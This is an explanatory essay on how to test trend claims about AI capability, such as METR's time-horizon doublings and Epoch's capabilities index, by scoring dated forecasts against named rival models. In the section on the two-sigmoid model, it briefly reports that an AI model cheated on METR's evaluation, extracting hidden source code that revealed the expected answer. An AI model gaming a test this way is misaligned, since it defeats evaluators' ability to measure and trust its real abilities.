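# Testing claims about AI progress with forecasts scored against a rival model

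## Trend claims about AI and the idea of testing them by forecast

A trend claim about artificial intelligence is a statement about how some measure of AI capability changes over time, for instance that it doubles every seven months. People draw large conclusions from such claims, such as how many years remain until AI systems match humans at most work, but they disagree about which claims are true. One way to test the claims is to have each side forecast the measure for a future date and later compare both forecasts with what happened.

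The best-known chart in the argument over AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each point is an AI model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, and the vertical axis shows the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the task length by the same factor, and a length that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line.

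When METR (2026) released revised estimates in January, it described its finding as a steady exponential increase. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the revised chart as a change of pace, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold since. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A reader who expects growth to stop will see the same points as the steep part of an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling.

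In November 2026 a similar dispute arose over a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. METR had spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express (2026), in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quoted the main result, which was that on Anthropic's own version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a constant rate with a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counters that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from the company catching up with the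 frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the claims.

### The measures that people forecast

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Its ceiling is 100%, or somewhat lower if the benchmark contains errors, and its floor is often above zero, since guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores tend to follow an S-curve between floor and ceiling over time, and that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that capability is levelling off, because scores flatten near the ceiling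 even if capability keeps growing. Scores start low again on new benchmarks. On GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced in November 2026 to cover fields from chip design to law, the best model scores 12%.

METR designed its measure to cover a far wider range. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. It may also fail at the task.

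To get the number, METR first times skilled people on the tasks, and where no human time exists a researcher estimates the length. The model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. With a little rearranging, the formula that METR gave in a methodological note of March 2026 is

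P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half. Setting it to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. The fitted curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a two-in-three chance of completing a one-hour task and a little under a one-in-four chance of completing a ten-hour task. The gap between the two horizons is wide for most models, so a horizon forecast means little without a success rate.

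Naam reads METR's chart as showing that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to that account, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

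METR has published two doubling times that are often cited in debates about AI progress. Its 2025 paper put the doubling time at 207 days, about seven months, over 2019–2025. A table in its January 2026 release put it at 89 days for data since 2024. Over a year, the first implies growth by a factor of 3.4 and the second by a factor of 17. The two figures cover different years and use different sets of tasks, so "METR's doubling time" is ambiguous unless the figure is specified. METR has also since revised individual time horizons. The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

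The third measure tries to get round the ceiling on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In the method that Ho and colleagues set out, every model m has a capability C and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues gave the procedure no dates, yet the estimated capabilities of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year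 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Epoch AI publishes the index in rescaled points, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees when Hong tested them on real tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT gives Epoch AI's estimate that scores have risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and a figure of 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*,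 2026).

A steady climb in ECI points and a steady doubling of the time horizon are much the same claim, so two people can disagree about whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" while agreeing on every number. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of the horizon fairly closely (R² of 0.85). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

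### Three shapes of growth

Write H(t) for the time horizon after time t, and H₀ for its value at the start.

Under exponential growth the doubling time d never changes:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Superexponential growth is any growth in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In a common version each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took, so that with q = 0.9 a first doubling of six months precedes a second of 5.4 months. The number of doublings completed by time t is then n(t), and

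H(t) = H₀ · 2^n(t), where n(t) = ln(1 − (1 − q)t/d) / ln q

This formula reaches infinity at a finite date, t = d/(1 − q). A forecaster can use the curve for the years before that date without believing that the quantity will become infinite.

Sigmoid growth, the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and bends towards a ceiling L:

H(t) = L / (1 + (L/H₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

The table starts all three at one hour with d set to six months. The values are in hours.

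| Growth | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Superexponential (q = 0.9) | 1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 29 | 415 | about 39,700 |
| Sigmoid (L = 100 hours) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 72 |

After one year, the highest and lowest values differ by about 12%. Even after two years, both alternatives are within a factor of two of the exponential, and METR's estimate of a single model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. By the fourth year, the curves give very different horizons.

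"Accelerating" is a vaguer word than any of these. It can mean one exponential followed by a faster one, as in the forum post's shift from threefold to tenfold growth a year, or it can mean a doubling time that keeps shrinking. These claims lead to very different forecasts for 2028, and someone who says only that progress is speeding up has committed to neither. Equal multiplications of the time horizon also may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

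### Turning a claim into a test

A *point forecast* is a single number for a future quantity, normally the forecaster's median, the value they think is as likely to prove too low as too high. Ho and colleagues make one by extending their straight line to a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028. A *predictive distribution* spreads probability over all possible values. For the same quantity, a forecaster might put 25% on anything below 4.0, 50% on the range from 4.0 to 4.8, and 25% on anything higher. A distribution takes more work to write down, but unlike a point forecast, it shows how surprised the forecaster would be by a result of 3.5.

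*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of forty events a 70% chance, about twenty-eight of them happen. Outcomes also exceed the forecaster's medians about half the time. A single hit or miss is little evidence about calibration, so judging it takes many forecasts.

*Resolution* means settling a forecast by a source, a date and a rule that everyone has accepted beforehand. For example, a forecast could be settled by "the highest score for a publicly released model on Epoch AI's ECI page on 31 December 2027". The words "publicly released" matter because the argument over Anthropic depends on whether unreleased models count. Units also need to be defined, since a horizon of "one week" could mean 40 working hours or 168 hours on the clock, a difference of about two doublings.

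A *rival model* is the named alternative that the forecast is scored against, with its parameters fixed in advance. An example is "The 50% horizon will double every 207 days from its value on 1 January." A claim such as "Growth will be slower than you think" does not qualify because it specifies no parameters.

Suppose, then, that the leading 50% horizon stands at ten hours, and one person thinks the 89-day doubling will continue. A test would go like this:

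1. Name the rival. Here it is the older 207-day doubling, starting from the same ten hours.
2. Choose the question. "The highest 50% horizon on METR's page one year from now" will do if the rule also covers a missing measurement. METR tells readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts its results, that it may skip certain releases entirely.
3. State the numbers. The 89-day claim gives about 172 hours after a year and the rival about 34. Each side adds a predictive distribution if it can.
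4. Wait. People find this step the hardest. When GPT-5's 25-minute horizon came out, a commenter under tdo's post called it strong evidence against a superexponential forecast of four hours by the end of 2025. The year still had months to run, and the argument leaned on a guess that no bigger model would appear in them.
5. Score both sides by the same rule, fixed beforehand. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint between 34 and 172 hours is about 76, so a result of 60 hours lies closer to the rival.
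6. Decide how far to change one's mind. That depends on how much more probable one side had made the result than the other. An outcome of 76 hours should move hardly anyone if both sides attached similar uncertainty to their numbers, and an outcome of 30 hours ought to cost the 89-day claim a good deal of its support.

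## Why a good fit to past data does not settle which trend is right

A curve that fits past data better can still be the worse forecast. Researchers often compare trend claims by fitting each curve to existing measurements and preferring the one with the smaller error, because this is faster than waiting a year for a result. A paper from February 2026 is a good example, because METR published a relevant result eleven days later.

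### The sigmoid of February 2026

METR considered a sigmoid as an alternative to its seven-month doubling in its 2025 paper, but set it aside because the fitted curve began to flatten only far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to newer data, using METR's 50% horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, so if the curve was right, growth had already been slowing for eight months.

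They then compared the curves' errors. For each model, they squared the gap between the horizon on the curve and METR's estimate, then averaged the squares. The mean squared error was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Much of that difference comes from how the two teams fitted their curves. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's three parameters to minimise squared error in minutes. METR chose the exponential's two parameters to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, which penalises a miss by a factor of two equally at four minutes and at four hours. If a curve puts GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, at 8 minutes, the squared error in minutes is 16. If it puts GPT-5 at 110 minutes when METR measured 137, a miss of only 20%, the squared error is 729. The last few models therefore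 almost entirely determine how well a curve scores in minutes, and only Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to do well on that scale.

In the same comparison, Ge and colleagues also tried a more elaborate exponential model, with separate terms for two sources of progress. Its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve. A plain exponential is a special case of this model, so if they had fitted it to minimize the error in minutes, it could not have done noticeably worse than METR's curve. They fitted it instead to whether AI models passed or failed individual tasks, which did not minimize the error in minutes.

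Ge and colleagues call the comparison "not fair" and note that every error in it is in-sample and that their own models have more parameters. They also say they are not making a rigorous forecast. They aimed to show that a plateau is a plausible alternative, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

METR says it doesn't fit S-curves because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This particular fit supports that reasoning, since some months of extra data moved its bend from the distant future into the past.

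### What METR measured next

METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, after a correction in March.

This was far from the sigmoid, whose ceiling was at most about five and a quarter hours. A curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out two months after the fitted inflection. The mean squared error was 27.37 over 15 models, which means the curve missed no model by more than about 20 minutes, so it was no higher than 2 hours 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out. It was lower still at the inflection, so its ceiling was less than twice that figure.

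METR had since changed its tasks, which complicates the comparison. Ge and colleagues used results from the original 170 tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The suite METR used for Opus 4.6 has about 230 tasks, including more long ones. GPT-5 scores higher on this suite, at about three hours, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Raising the sigmoid's ceiling in the same proportion brings it to about seven hours.

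Twelve hours is well above seven, but the measurement was imprecise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the suite has few very long tasks, many of them with guessed human times. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The Opus 4.6 result alone made the simple sigmoid look unlikely but did not quite rule it out. The case against the curve got much stronger on 8 May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its suite cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

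In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who see a levelling-off too soon. Second place went to energy forecasters who expected the growth of solar power to flatten year after year, and third to the United Nations for expecting falling birth rates to level off. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but he objects that people expect the end to arrive when they happen to be doing their analysis. For a trend nobody understands, he would assume by default that it will last about as long again as it already has.

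He is right about the simple sigmoid, but the exponential in the paper's comparison was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 gives about five and a half hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured. The 89-day doubling time that METR had published in January gives a little over twelve hours. So February's result supported a faster exponential, but it did little to separate the two curves that Ge and colleagues had compared, because both were too low.

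Alexander also treats the sigmoid as a prediction of the likely path, which the researchers who fitted it had declined to make. This only partly excuses them, because they also wrote that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and short-term results can count against that claim. To their credit, they published their code and a curve that others could check, whereas many people who expect a plateau never give a number.

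### The model with two sigmoids

The simple sigmoid was only half of the paper. Ge and colleagues' main proposal treats a model's horizon as the product of two things:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the capability that a model gets from its data, its size and ordinary training. "Reasoning" is the gain from further training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in late 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two are multiplied, gains in reasoning can sustain growth as base capability levels off, and the product can look exponential for years. The paper proves a version of this for the product of any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. Growth is exponential before the first inflection, slows between the first and the last, and then flattens out.

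In the fit to METR's data, the base sigmoid has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026. The two-sigmoid forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then bends towards a plateau. No result from the spring could therefore distinguish the two models, and Opus 4.6's result was far above both forecasts.

A test became possible in principle after July, but new measurements stopped at about that time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a convenient data point, but its horizon in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), dated 26 June, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. At the start of September, METR's results page still listed no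 horizon newer than May's.

The evidence since then is indirect, and most of it points away from a plateau. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues and METR's study of Anthropic both suggest continued rapid improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also saw no major obstacle at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Naam, however, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, though that is still some way from a plateau. None of this evidence scores Ge and colleagues' curve on the tasks they fitted it to, so the part of their forecast that differs from METR's still lacks a clean test.

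The forecast by Ge and colleagues may be hard to test at all, because they expect a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They leave it to others to judge whether one is coming, and they give no rule for recognising it. If horizons keep rising, a defender of the model can say that a breakthrough must have happened. To make the forecast testable, they would need to define in advance what counts as a breakthrough, or give the probability of one and forecast the horizon unconditionally.

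The paper later appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, with its title changed from a question to a denial, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past and still says the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast. It now also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Other curves through the same points

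The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. After METR measured GPT-5, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 argued in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* that horizons were growing faster than exponentially, along the curve

H(t) = C / (T − t)^q

which goes to infinity at the date T. C sets the scale and q the shape of the climb. With q set to 1, the squared error was already a third of the exponential's. Larger values of q fitted even better, all the way up to 40.

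In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, another user, gjm, read the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. The same mismatch later made the sigmoid look better than it was. With q at 2, the total error was 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons as well, its error dropped to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. Fitting both to logarithms also favoured the exponential. Valentin2026 agreed and added a correction to the post.

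This exchange went better than most because Valentin2026 had published the data and code, and the error came to light without waiting for new models. But fixing the error did not settle which curve to trust from then on. As gjm pointed out, a double exponential fits the same points about as well and implies much faster future growth, while a sigmoid has a lower error, helped by an extra parameter, and implies much slower growth.

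The hyperbola also shows how much one adjustable number can change a forecast. Valentin2026 listed the date when the curve reaches infinity for each whole value of q from 1 to 5. The dates run from 6 November 2025 to 11 December 2027, roughly six months apart. The first three, which Valentin2026 favoured, have now passed. Cotra notes that in mid-January 2026, more than two months after the earliest date, the longest horizon METR had measured was still about five hours. Someone who prefers q = 4 can still defend the hyperbola until May 2027.

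A more careful study also failed to show which trend is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian model that estimates abilities and difficulties together, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The model allows tasks that take humans equally long to differ in difficulty. The post tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to an exponentially growing horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

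All four models fitted about equally well, both on calibration and on a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a model predicts each result from the rest, but their forecasts are far apart. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, which uses it to forecast when AI could automate coding.

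| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date stayed where the author's prior assumptions had put it, so METR's results contained no information about it.

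These intervals are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exactly known. The horizon levels are also uncertain. The post estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, whereas a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model had produced 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The main result does not depend on which estimate is right. Someone who believes in the saturating curve and someone who believes in the quadratic can both cite the same data, and they disagree because of what they believed beforehand.

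### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science call building a theory to fit known facts "accommodation", and they have long argued over whether successful prediction is better evidence. In a well-known 1988 example from Patrick Maher, one person forecasts a hundred coin tosses, and the first 99 come out as forecast. Another person watches the first 99 tosses, writes down the results, and adds a guess about the hundredth. Both lists match the first 99 tosses, but nearly everyone would rather bet on the first person's forecast for the hundredth.

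John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. He held that how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends on their content, not on which came first. Mercury's orbit is a good case for his view. Astronomers had known for half a century that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows before Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity in 1915. The theory had nothing he could adjust to get the right answer, and physicists took the old observation as strong support for it.

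Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a way to accept both examples. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means treating accidents of the data as part of the pattern. Prediction is valuable because nobody can tune a theory to a measurement that does not exist yet. If a theory was not tuned to the old data, as with Mercury, that data can count for as much as new data.

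That condition is hard to meet in disputes over AI trends. An analyst chooses the family of curves, the starting date, the models that count as the frontier and the scale for measuring errors, usually after looking at the chart. No theory of AI progress determines these choices the way general relativity determined the prediction for Mercury's orbit.

Statisticians do have formal guards against overfitting. A common one is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For n data points and a curve with k parameters it is, up to a constant,

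AIC = n · ln(mean squared error) + 2k

and the curve with the lower value is preferable. On the errors that Ge and colleagues published, the sigmoid pays 2 points for its extra parameter and still comes out about 36 points ahead, an enormous margin. The criterion only makes sense if both curves aim at the same target, which these did not. Even a proper application would estimate how well each curve predicts fresh data from the period already covered, and the dispute is about the years after it.

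Readers don't have to check whether a dated forecast was tuned to the outcome, because the forecaster made it before the outcome was known. The forecaster may still have used a bad method or no method. The forecaster also has to commit to one curve, or to stated probabilities for several, because publishing five dates and later pointing to the one that came true is another way of tuning to the data.

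### How far held-out data can replace waiting

As a compromise between fitting past data and forecasting the future, an analyst can hide the later part of the record, fit each curve to the earlier part, and score its predictions against the hidden data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curves and four measures of capability. For METR's time horizons, the researchers started with the models up to January 2024, scored each curve's predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

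On three of the measures, including METR's, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

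Testing on held-out data is a good way to find needless flexibility in a statistical model. METR's standard method gives each AI model its own slope β. When METR held out whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them, a version with one slope for all models did better, because the separate slopes had been fitting noise.

A test on hidden data is weaker than a real forecast, because the people choosing the curves already know the later results. Epoch AI's researchers knew in April 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend, which is why they thought of fitting a separate line to those models. Hardly anyone would have done so in January 2024. Their test also compared only the curves they chose. On METR's time horizons, the slowest-growing of the eight was a plain exponential, so the test included no S-curve and could not have favoured a plateau.

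It also matters which data the analyst hides. The leave-one-out test in the four-trajectory study predicts each result using later results as well as earlier ones, so it mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps. Epoch AI's method always predicts forward, which is closer to testing how well a curve forecasts, but it can only test curves against changes that have already happened. If growth levels off in 2027, data up to 2026 won't include that change, however the analyst splits it.

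## Choosing a rival model and questions on which the two disagree

A forecast can come true without supporting the trend claim behind it. Someone who believes in the 89-day doubling might predict only that METR's longest time horizon will rise during 2026, but a rise would also fit the 207-day doubling and most S-curves. A useful test needs a rival model with fixed numbers and a question on which the two models' forecasts clearly differ.

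### Kinds of rival

Before the test starts, both sides should agree on the rival model's version, data, parameters and start date. Otherwise someone can adjust the rival after seeing the result. The label "METR's trend" specifies none of these. For instance, GPT-5 has different time horizons on METR's old and new tasks, and choosing between them afterwards can move every later forecast by about 30%.

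People's views change too, so anyone who scores a forecast against "the AI 2027 view" has to say which month's view they mean. AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. When it came out, its authors Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave 2028, 2031 and 2031 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. By November their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

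The simplest rival model predicts no change, and it sometimes beats people's forecasts. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been under 0.5% and came out at 0.625%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. The forecasters did better on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. Their median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%, while no change would have meant a score of 24.5%.

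A long winning record for a forecast of no change can also mislead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes fifty years on average to happen, and until then the people who said 0% have a better record than the people who said 2%. With time horizons, however, anyone who expects growth will probably beat a forecast of no change, so beating it does little to show how fast time horizons are growing.

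A model that continues the existing trend is harder to beat and usually a better rival, especially for testing claims that the trend is about to change. The choice of trend still matters. A superexponential forecast might beat the 207-day doubling trend only because growth has been faster since 2024, which a plain exponential with an 89-day doubling time would also capture. Anyone who claims that the doubling time keeps shrinking should therefore have to beat the 89-day exponential.

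One advantage of using an opponent's published model is that somebody believes it. If one side invents the rival model, it can choose a weak one. But few people publish a model complete enough to forecast a number for a given date, and those who do may attach conditions, as Ge and colleagues did when they made an exception for breakthroughs.

When no model exists for a quantity, the median forecast of a crowd can serve as the rival. Scoring against it tests whether a forecaster knows something the crowd doesn't. It tests a trend claim less well, because the median mixes the views of people who expect different trends. The median also depends on who is in the crowd. Epoch AI's respondents came mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. A crowd of economists might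 have given very different forecasts.

In a dispute about a trend, the best rival is the opponent's numerical forecast, if there is one. If not, the natural substitute is a forecast that the trend will continue at a stated rate. In either case, a forecast of no change is also worth scoring, because a forecast that does worse than that needs an explanation.

### A default for trends nobody understands

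If the rival model assumes that a trend will continue, it also needs an assumption about how long. Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law as his default: a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. On Astral Codex Ten, he dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

The calculation is short. Suppose a trend has lasted A years so far and will last T years in total, and an observer comes across it at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, A/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another t years if T is at least A + t, which is the same as A/T being at most A/(A + t). The chance of that is A/(A + t), so

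P(trend ends within t years) = t / (A + t)

With A = 7 and t = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. With t = 7 it is one half, so the median is seven more years. The mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser that, according to its sign, last erupted ten minutes ago. The formula gives a 60/70, or 86%, chance of an eruption in the next hour.

The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment and knows nothing else of use. Neither assumption quite holds for AI, because people tend to write about a trend just after a striking development, and they know a fair amount about data centres under construction. Alexander says that a real understanding of the process, where available, is better than the rule. He wants people who predict a plateau either to produce a model of chips and algorithms or to explain why they depart from the default.

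The answer also depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If it began with GPT-1, which Alexander places in 2017, it is nine years old and its chance of ending within two years falls to 18%. But the 89-day doubling dates only from 2024, so it was two years old at the start of 2026, and the formula gave it a 50% chance of ending within another two. A forecaster can therefore use the same rule to defend the claim that AI will keep improving and to doubt that horizons will keep doubling every three months.

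The rule is incomplete as a rival because it predicts when the trend will end but not what follows. A steady doubling can end because growth stops or because it speeds up. Forecasting the time horizon would therefore also require a growth rate for the years after the change, or probabilities for several rates. Even then, the rule would not support confident extrapolation, since it gives Alexander's seven-year trend only an even chance of lasting until 2033.

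### How much a question can reveal

METR's January 2026 table gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Suppose one side extrapolates from that value using the 207-day doubling time and the other using the 89-day one. For a date t days after the release, they forecast horizons of 320 · 2^(t/207) and 320 · 2^(t/89) minutes. These numbers were all public by the end of January, so both sides could have committed to their forecasts before 5 February, the first date in the table.

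| Date | Days since release | 207-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 0 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 5 February 2026 | 73 | 6.8 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 31 December 2026 | 402 | 20.5 hours | 122 hours |

The forecasts for February differ by a factor of 1.4 and those for December by a factor of 6. Whether these gaps are large enough to tell the two models apart depends on how uncertain each forecast is. If both sides give the natural logarithm of the horizon a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, each expects the result to fall within a factor of 1.65 of its median about two-thirds of the time.

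The likelihood ratio is the probability that one side gave to the result, divided by the probability that the other side gave to it. Write x for the logarithm of the measured horizon, and m₁ and m₂ for the logarithms of the two medians. For normal distributions with the same σ,

ln(likelihood ratio) = [(x − m₂)² − (x − m₁)²] / (2σ²)

If the side with median m₁ is right, (x − m₁)² averages σ² and (x − m₂)² averages σ² + d², where d is the difference between m₁ and m₂. The expected gap in log-likelihood is therefore

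d² / (2σ²)

For February, d is 0.32 and the gap is 0.21, so the typical likelihood ratio is e^0.21, or about 1.2. That would move someone from 50% to about 55% confidence in the side that was right. Even if one side is exactly right, chance will put the measurement closer to the other side's forecast 37% of the time.

For December, d is 1.78 and the gap is 6.4, so the typical ratio is about 580. The measurement would be closer to the wrong forecast only about 4% of the time. Waiting helps so much because d grows in proportion to the time since the start, and the formula squares d. The typical ratio reaches 10 after about eight months, in late July 2026.

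These figures are sensitive to σ, and 0.5 is probably too small for long horizons. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 from measurement error alone.

| σ | Typical ratio, 5 February | Typical ratio, 31 December | Chance that December's result is nearer the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 580 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 17 | 12% |
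| 1.0 | 1.05 | 4.9 | 19% |

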